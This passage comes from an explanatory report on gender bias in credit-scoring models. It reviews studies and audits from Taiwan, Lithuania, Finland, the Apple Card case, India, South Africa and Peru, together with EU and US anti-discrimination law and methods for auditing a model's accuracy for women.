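Andreeva and Matuszyk looked for the closest proxies for gender using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which variables remain linked after accounting for the others. Gender was directly linked to marital status, income and occupation. Removing all three along with gender lowered the AUC from 0.890 to 0.881, a small but statistically significant loss. A rule against proxies would therefore make lenders' predictions somewhat worse. It would also need a limit on how strongly an input may be related to gender, and the researchers found no clear legal guidance on that.

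### Guessing gender from Taiwanese card records

Training a model to predict gender from the other inputs is one way to measure how much they reveal about it. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* does this with the records of 30,000 Taiwanese card customers. It tests 12 combinations of two types of model, three ways of balancing defaulters against repayers, and inputs with or without personal details such as age and marital status. The highest AUC was 0.65, so the other inputs predicted gender better than chance but not reliably.

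According to the abstract, these predictions used purely non-sensitive and financial inputs. But in the results section, the set-ups with age and marital status did best, so the figure for financial records alone must be lower. Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the latest bill were the strongest predictors of gender.

A model can contain information about gender without making worse predictions for women, so the study is wrong to treat this leakage as proof of hidden discrimination. In Lee and Yang's supermarket data, proxies sometimes made predictions for women more accurate. The Taiwanese default models also came close to equal treatment on three common measures of fairness. Those measures don't include calibration, so the models may still have overestimated or underestimated women's risk.

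Lenders' data vary widely in how much they reveal about gender. Kelley and colleagues predicted gender with up to 91 per cent accuracy at another lender, although accuracy and AUC are not directly comparable.

### Equal prices and unequal risk in Lithuania

A lender can charge women and men the same interest and still overcharge women, if the women are safer borrowers. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) looks for this in 10,893 consumer loans made over 12 years on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where investors fund loans to individuals. Women received 45 per cent of the loans.

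Men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. They were younger, with an average age of 34.7 compared with 40.2 for women, so the study used regression to compare borrowers with the same age, credit rating, loan amount and education. Among the 9,707 loans with suitable data, men's odds of default were still 37 per cent higher. If 6 per cent of women with a given profile defaulted, about 8 per cent of men with the same profile would. A second regression showed no statistically significant difference in the interest rates that women and men paid.

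The platform therefore seems to have charged the same price for different risks, as the US online lender did. The study concludes that women were subsidising men, but it doesn't calculate the platform's returns on their loans, so the size of any subsidy is unknown. Some of its more dramatic comparisons may also be unreliable. Among borrowers paying 23 per cent interest, none of the women and 14 per cent of the men defaulted, but very few loans may have had that exact rate.

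The data also lack information on households. If more of the women lived with a second earner, that could explain part of their better repayment. The analysis did not cover the platform's scoring model either. Women took out close to half of the loans, so a shortage of women in the data is probably not the main cause.

### What EU law requires

The platform had to follow Directive 2004/113/EC, the EU law on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services. It forbids direct discrimination, or treating someone less favourably because of their sex. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

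Under Article 5 of the directive, using sex in the calculations for insurance and related financial services must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals. The original text let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed a difference in risk, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that option in the Test-Achats case in March 2011.

The case was about insurance, but *Gender as a Risk Factor* and Andreeva and Matuszyk both treat the principle of equal treatment as ruling out gender in credit scores. Andreeva and Matuszyk also cite research that found women and men still paid different car insurance premiums after the ruling, because insurers could use proxies for gender, such as a customer's profession.

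Under these rules, the car-loan bank's model that includes gender would discriminate directly against men. Its gender-blind model would avoid that problem. A woman could still argue that the gender-blind model disadvantaged her indirectly, for example by overstating how much being single adds to her credit risk, and the bank would have to justify using it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by regulating how lenders build their models. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people the system will assess. Whoever builds the system must look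 for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them.

This doesn't mean a lender needs equal numbers of women and men. If 14 per cent of its applicants are women, it could argue that a sample with 14 per cent women is representative. But that sample might still contain too few female defaulters to support accurate predictions. Because of selective labels, a sample can also match the lender's approved customers but not its applicants. A lender would learn more from testing accuracy separately for women than from counting them, and European lenders are better placed to run such tests than American ones. EU data protection law doesn't include gender among the types of data it specially restricts, and the car-loan bank had recorded it.

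The AI Act as adopted applied these requirements to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so a lender's current obligations depend on whether that amendment took effect.

### A Finnish man refused credit

In Finland, a credit company refused a man's online application for credit to buy building materials. Its scoring system gave points for gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women because men, as a group, had more payment defaults. Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers. The man had no record of payment defaults, and the company had not examined his own finances.

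In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was discrimination. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop using the method and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

The tribunal objected to judging the man by how other men behaved, even though the company's statistics may well have been correct. Taken literally, that objection would apply to almost any credit model. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite the statistician David Hand, who points out that nobody can estimate a probability from a single person, so every predicted risk comes from the records of other people. A model that uses late payments, for example, judges an applicant by the records of other late payers. Late payment differs from gender because people have some control over whether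 they pay on time, and the law doesn't protect late payers as a group.

The Finnish case also shows how using gender can harm individual men. The scoring system favoured women, as a gender-aware model would at the car-loan bank, and a man with a clean record lost his loan.

### What US law forbids

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating based on sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. Congress added race, age and several other characteristics in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which sets the detailed rules for most lenders, and revised it in April 2026.

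The revised rules in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) let a scoring model use age if the model is statistically sound and doesn't count old age against anyone, but they allow no other protected characteristic as an input. A US lender therefore can't add gender to its model or train separate models for women and men. The lender also couldn't use the European bank's gender-blind model, which includes marital status.

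Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking applicants their sex. The main exception is mortgage lenders, who must ask so that regulators can monitor them. Any lender may collect this information for a self-test, a study of its own compliance, but may not use it to judge applications.

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 rule removed prices and reasons for refusal from the information that lenders must report on small-business credit. With less detailed data than planned, it will be harder to check whether firms owned by women pay more than their risk justifies.

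### Disparate impact after 2026

From 1977 Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", usually known as disparate impact. A neutral policy could be unlawful if it hurt one group disproportionately and had no legitimate justification. A woman could use the test to challenge a gender-blind model without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change on 22 April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July.

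The CFPB bases its decision mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that mention the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of someone's sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. The bureau also worries that the threat of these claims leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent.

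Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is hard to prove, especially with automated models. A model trained mostly on men could overestimate women's risk without anyone intending it, and a woman would then have little chance of showing that the lender broke the revised rule.

The rule still forbids proxies that a lender designs or applies to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. This ban appears to cover the approach that worked best for Kelley and colleagues, giving the lending model a guess at each applicant's gender. For-profit lenders could previously set up special credit programmes for women who would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they may no longer use sex as a condition for joining one.

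Courts may still overturn the CFPB's rule. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court has held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule, arguing that the bureau exceeded its authority and didn't follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October.

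Lenders can't ignore disparate impact in the meantime, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages and some states have their own rules. But federal enforcement is weakening more broadly. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

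The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. A lender that wanted to correct its model's errors for women would face a similar difficulty, because the most direct correction uses gender.

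### Should lenders be allowed to use gender?

Sean Higgins, one of the researchers on the Dominican project, told MIT Technology Review that US law should change. He argues that algorithms should use characteristics such as gender, and that banks can't build in checks for bias if they don't have the data. The evidence from lenders supports part of his case. In the audit of the US online lender, adding gender and race corrected the overestimate of women's risk. At the European bank, some unmarried women didn't get loans because gender was left out.

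But using gender won't always help women. At the Asian card issuer, women defaulted more often than men, so a model that used gender might well have raised their predicted risk. Some women with good records would then have been denied credit because of how other women behaved, as the Finnish man was because of other men.

Andrew Selbst, the law professor who opposes a quick change, fears that lenders could start "discriminating wildly in a way that's very hard to police". At present, a US regulator only has to find gender among a model's inputs to establish a violation. If the law allowed gender, the regulator would have to judge whether its weight in the model was justified, using evidence from the lender that might be poor. If the lender had few female borrowers in some category, a high default rate among them could be due to chance. Past refusals could also have left the lender with an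 unrepresentative group of female borrowers.

Higgins's argument for checks is easier to accept than his argument for gender-aware decisions. A lender can use gender to measure AUC and calibration for women without giving it to the model that scores applicants. Kelley and colleagues went further and used gender to choose a model's settings, which reduced discrimination with little loss of profit. Selbst's worry applies less here, because every applicant with the same inputs would still get the same score. Outside mortgages, though, most US lenders would first have to collect gender for a self-test or estimate it from names.

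## Apple Card and audits of lenders in India, South Africa and Peru

Auditors usually compare how often a lender approves women and men, how much it lends them and what it charges them. A lender can pass such an audit with a model that predicts poorly for women. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination in the Apple Card, but its findings concern credit decisions, not the accuracy of predictions. An audit of an Indian lender also focused mainly on decisions. Studies of lenders in South Africa and Peru examined repayment more closely and found that women tended to default less often than men with similar scores, although women were not a minority at either lender.

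### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. On 7 November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, according to Fortune (2019). For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues identified 2,408 tweets about the case.

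In *About the Apple Card*, David's wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote that she had a longer US credit history than he did, a higher credit score and no late payments. Apple Card staff told her the limit was "just the algorithm". After the tweets spread, they raised it to match his without a real explanation.

Axios' *Regulators investigate Apple Card's algorithms for gender bias* (2019) reports that Goldman replied that it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status. Goldman suspected that some spouses had built up less credit history of their own because they had only been authorised users of earlier cards, which let them spend on someone else's account. The Apple Card had no joint accounts, so many couples applied separately at about the same time and could easily compare limits.

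Complaints like these can't show whether a lender treats women worse in general. Suppose 10,000 couples apply, and in 400 of them one spouse's limit is at least ten times the other's. Even if the higher limit is equally likely to go to either spouse, about 200 wives will have far lower limits than their husbands, and they could post many convincing complaints on Twitter. Some husbands did get lower limits than their wives. A Fortune journalist had a limit of 20,000 dollars, while the journalist's husband had 7,500.

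### What New York's regulator checked

The New York State Department of Financial Services announced an investigation on 9 November 2019 and published its report on 23 March 2021. It reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Banking Dive reports that investigators also read thousands of pages of records and interviewed applicants and witnesses. They looked for both deliberate discrimination and unequal outcomes from neutral rules.

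The department found neither. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and Goldman could explain its decision for everyone who had complained to the department. The factors it used included applicants' credit scores, income, debts, missed payments and how much of their existing credit limits they were using. The department did criticise poor customer service and a lack of transparency. During the investigation, the companies dropped a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing against their limits.

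Many spouses thought they deserved the same credit limit because they shared bank accounts and cards. Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* quotes the department as saying that lenders don't have to treat authorised users like account holders and may consider many other factors. Suppose a husband opened a card 15 years ago and added his wife as an authorised user. Both have spent on it ever since, but only he is responsible for the debt, so a lender may count the account's good record less in her favour.

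That explanation fits Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's case less well, because she says she had a longer credit history and a higher credit score than her husband. Her income may have been part of the reason, since her tax returns listed her as a homemaker.

The department compared similar women and men, which is a reasonable test for unequal treatment but a weak test of accuracy. A gender-blind model gives the same prediction to any two people with the same inputs, so it should almost always pass. The invented lender's model would also pass, even though it predicts about twice the true risk for women with short credit files.

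Investigators could have found such an error only by comparing predictions with repayment. The card was 79 days old when the complaints began, so nobody could yet have been 90 days overdue. More data existed by 2021, but the department's published findings don't include default rates, AUC or calibration for women and men.

The findings don't give women's share of the training sample either. A new card has no past customers, so Goldman must have built its first model from other borrowers' records, and the public doesn't know how many of those borrowers were women. *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (Goodwin, 2021) reports the department's warning that the data lenders use to develop and test models can perpetuate unintended bias. That warning was about credit data in general, and the case is not evidence for or against the claim that a mostly male sample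 makes predictions for women worse.

Outside researchers can't settle the matter. In January 2022 Li and colleagues asked the department for the applicants' gender, race, age, income, credit scores and limits. In June the department replied that it had found no single record containing all of these. It refused to release a spreadsheet with some of them, citing Goldman's trade secrets, the confidentiality of bank investigations and applicants' privacy. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan, whom Li and colleagues quote, argued that the investigation fell far short of modern standards for auditing algorithms. She also had no doubt that the algorithm discriminated, though the public evidence doesn't establish this.

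### Few women applicants at Lendingkart

Lendingkart, an Indian company that lends working capital to small businesses, is closer to the case of a model trained mostly on men because most of its applicants are men, according to *Check Your Bias!* by Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly. They don't give women's share of the applicants or of the training sample. Women's World Banking, a non-profit that promotes women's access to finance, audited Lendingkart with the University of Zurich. The organisation data.org supported the work, and Lendingkart took part as a partner.

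The auditors compared women's and men's credit scores, approval rates, loan sizes, interest rates and collateral, along with the scores of refused applicants. The only difference they found was a small but statistically significant gap in approval rates in men's favour. It disappeared when they left out applications that Lendingkart had refused under fixed policy rules. For example, the company phones applicants to check that they own the business, and a larger share of women than men turn out not to own it. Some of these women are applying for a male relative who may already have borrowed.

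Leaving out these refusals makes sense when judging the scoring model, but the refusals still reduce the number of women in the next training sample. If some women who apply on behalf of male relatives pass the check, their loans will be recorded as women's even though a man's business has to repay them. That would make women's repayment look more like men's than it is.

*In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart* (Kelly, 2022) reports that women and men had similar scores and the same repayment rate. This is some evidence that, on average, the scores were about equally well calibrated for both sexes. But Kelly gives neither the repayment rate nor the number of women. With 500 female borrowers and a 5 per cent default rate, for example, the margin of error on the women's rate would be almost two percentage points. Equal averages also don't show whether the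 model ranks women accurately.

Kelly attributes a slight gender imbalance to the small number of women applying. The low number of applicants can explain why women receive few of the loans, but it doesn't by itself explain a lower approval rate.

The auditors also used reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Mirpourian and colleagues describe two methods. In one, auditors fit a logistic regression to approved applicants' repayment records and use it to predict the risk of refused applicants. They count anyone with a predicted risk below 10 per cent as a false refusal. In the other, they group similar applicants. If a group includes both approved and refused people, and fewer than half of the approved borrowers fell behind, they count everyone refused in that group as a false refusal.

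These cut-offs are so far apart that refusing a woman with an estimated risk of 30 per cent counts as correct under the first method and as a false refusal under the second.

Neither regression nor matching is good at detecting harm from a mostly male sample. A regression fitted mainly to men's loans may repeat the lender's errors about women. Matching can have the same problem if it compares refused women with approved men. Matching also works poorly for an automated lender, which makes the same decision about any two people with the same inputs. If the lender approved one applicant and refused another at the same time, their inputs must have differed in a way that affected the decision.

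The same project audited a large Mexican bank and a Colombian fintech company. The auditors used reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, and concluded that both lenders refused too many creditworthy women. At the Mexican bank, refused women had an average score of 545, compared with 539 for refused men. But approved women also scored higher than approved men (561 compared with 554), so the gap among refused applicants may only mean that the women who applied had better scores overall. The auditors proposed checking their estimates by approving a random selection of borderline applicants, but the Mexican bank had other priorities.

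At Lendingkart, the auditors were most concerned about the shortage of women applicants, which they warned could bias the company's models over time. They helped design a product and marketing pilot to attract more women. They don't report testing whether the shortage had already made predictions for women less accurate.

### Different cut-offs for women and men in South Africa

*Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024) uses repayment data, which the Apple Card findings lacked. The guide was written for CGAP, a partnership of development organisations based at the World Bank. Its data cover 15,138 "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in instalments, from TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa. Women received 67.7 per cent of the loans. By the guide's definition, 6.4 per cent of women's loans and 8.1 per cent of men's went bad. The difference of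 1.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

As with the US online lender, women's lower default rate alone doesn't show that lenders hold them to a higher standard, though Caire and Fernandez Vidal take it as a sign that they do. The guide's comparison of women and men with similar scores is better evidence.

| Risk band | Women's loans that went bad | Men's loans that went bad |
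|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 5 (highest risk) | 11.9% | 13.0% |

Women defaulted less often than men in every score band except the safest. The bands seem to be of similar size, and if so, women's default rate was about one percentage point lower than that of men with similar scores. The bank's gender-blind score therefore seems to have missed more than half of the overall difference in default rates between men and women. A shortage of women in the data is unlikely to be the cause, because women received two-thirds of the loans.

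Caire and Fernandez Vidal then simulated a lender that wants no more than 5 per cent of its loans to go bad. The lender could use one cut-off for everyone, or set separate cut-offs for women and men so that 5 per cent of each group's loans go bad.

| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 78.6% | 88.5% |
| Men approved | 78.9% | 68.7% |
| Approved women's loans that went bad | 4.3% | 5.0% |
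| Approved men's loans that went bad | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Everyone approved | 79% | 83% |

The overall figure of 83 per cent is slightly too high, since the approval rates for women and men imply about 82. More importantly, everyone in the simulation had already received a loan. The simulation shows how many of these borrowers the lender could have kept while reducing its losses, but not what would happen if it approved women it had previously refused.

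We can also use the published percentages to work out whether the women who gained were good risks, which the RappiCard study left unclear. Separate cut-offs add 9.9 per cent of the women and drop 10.2 per cent of the men. By our calculation, about 11 per cent of the added women's loans and 16 per cent of the dropped men's loans went bad, so the lender would have replaced riskier men with safer women. Caire and Fernandez Vidal set the cut-offs using the outcomes of these same loans, so the results might be somewhat worse for new customers.

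Training separate models for women and men raised approvals only slightly further, to 84 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the estimated level of risk for each sex, and little came from better ranking applicants within each sex. This fits the RappiCard results, where separate models didn't improve AUC.

TymeBank didn't adopt any of these changes, and its model remains gender-blind because of South African credit law. AB Bank, a lender in Zambia, added gender to its scoring model in 2019. Women's share of its small loans then rose from 57 per cent to 60 per cent, and the share of scored loans that went bad fell from 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent for women and from 7 per cent to 3.5 per cent for men. The bank had also started sending riskier applicants through a separate manual process, so the lower rates can't be attributed to the new model alone.

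The guide gives no AUC for women and men at either bank. It doesn't show who was in the training sample for TymeBank's original model, or how applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

### Loan officers and automatic approval in Peru

A bank can also treat women worse when its staff make the decisions. In *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026) studied 1,883 small businesses that applied to a large Peruvian bank in 2012 and 2013. About half the applicants were women. Each applicant took a test of personality, intelligence and honesty that produced a credit score. Those who scored above a threshold automatically received a loan offer, with the size based on their score. Loan officers assessed everyone else and had more discretion over loan size.

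The researchers compared applicants just above and just below the threshold, who should be similar apart from how the bank decided. Loan officers offered loans to about 80 per cent of both women and men. But in the six months after applying, women below the threshold were 18 percentage points less likely than men to take out a new loan from any lender, after accounting for differences such as business sales. Those who borrowed received about 61 per cent less. Above the threshold, neither difference was statistically significant.

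Automatic approval seems to have helped women. Women just above the approval threshold were about 26 percentage points more likely to take out a loan than women just below it. Whether it helped women more than men is less certain, because that comparison rests on 279 people and the estimated difference of 21 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23.

Arraiz and colleagues think loan officers offered women smaller loans, which fewer of them accepted. But they didn't see the terms of rejected offers, and the loan sizes in their main comparison include loans from other lenders. In the smaller set of loans from the bank alone, the gap in loan size between women and men was not statistically significant. The problem may also have been temporary, because the bank did little small-business lending before the pilot and its officers may have had limited experience with such borrowers.

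The equal treatment above the threshold is little evidence of the test's accuracy, because everyone there received an offer and approval rates would have been equal even if the scores had been random. The repayment results are more informative. Two years after applying, women on both sides of the threshold were less likely than men to have overdue debt. Above it, women and men had similar scores and borrowed similar amounts, so the test may have overestimated women's risk relative to men's.

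The developers first built this version of the test from 920 pilot tests in Africa. Arraiz and colleagues don't report how many of those tests women took or give the AUC by gender, so their results can't be used to link any error to the training sample.

A World Bank research programme paid for the study. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the company that developed the test had shared the cost of introducing it at the Peruvian bank. One of the researchers works for IDB Invest, which is part of the same group as the IDB.

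### How to check for a sample problem

To detect harm from a shortage of women in the training data, an audit has to measure both the shortage and the accuracy of predictions for each sex. The Women's World Banking scorecard has six questions about scores, approvals and loan terms, and a lender could answer all six correctly even if its model ranks women inaccurately. Mirpourian and colleagues list the more relevant checks as additional ones, including the balance of women and men in the portfolio and the model's accuracy for each.

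Auditors should start by counting women at every stage, because different stages call for different remedies. The table shows a hypothetical lender.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started an application | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| Finished it | 4,000 | 12,000 | 25% |
| Passed the policy rules | 3,000 | 10,500 | 22% |
| Approved by the model | 1,500 | 6,300 | 19% |
| Took the loan and have a known outcome | 1,200 | 5,600 | 18% |
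| Defaulted | 72 | 448 | 14% |

A third of the women who start applying to this lender don't finish, compared with a seventh of the men, so simplifying the form might add more women to the sample than changing the model would. The last row matters most for measuring accuracy, because only 72 of the 1,200 women in the lender's records defaulted.

The next step is to calculate AUC separately for women and men, using predictions for customers the model didn't train on. Suppose it is 0.70 for women and 0.75 for men. Even if the lender rotates the test set so that every customer is used for testing, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a margin of error of about 0.07 for the difference, so the gap of 0.05 could be due to chance. Halving the margin would take about four times as many customers of each sex, so a small lender may need to combine several years of loans.

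Errors in the average level of predicted risk can be easier to detect. If the model predicts an average default risk of 8 per cent for these women and 6 per cent default, it overestimates their risk by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Auditors should also compare predicted and actual default rates within bands of predicted risk, though with 240 women in each of five bands, the margin grows to about three points. Auditors who can see prices and repayments but not predictions could use the profit test instead.

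These checks cover only approved customers, so the lender would also have to approve a random selection of the women it normally refuses, much as the auditors proposed in Mexico.

If the model predicts worse for women, the auditors need to find out whether the sample is the cause. They can keep all 1,200 women, retrain the model with fewer men, and see whether women's predicted risks move closer to their actual default rate. They can also train it with 300, 600 and then 1,200 women and compare the AUC for women on the same test customers. If the AUC is still rising at 1,200, more women's records should help. If it has levelled off, the lender probably needs better information about each woman or a different kind of model.
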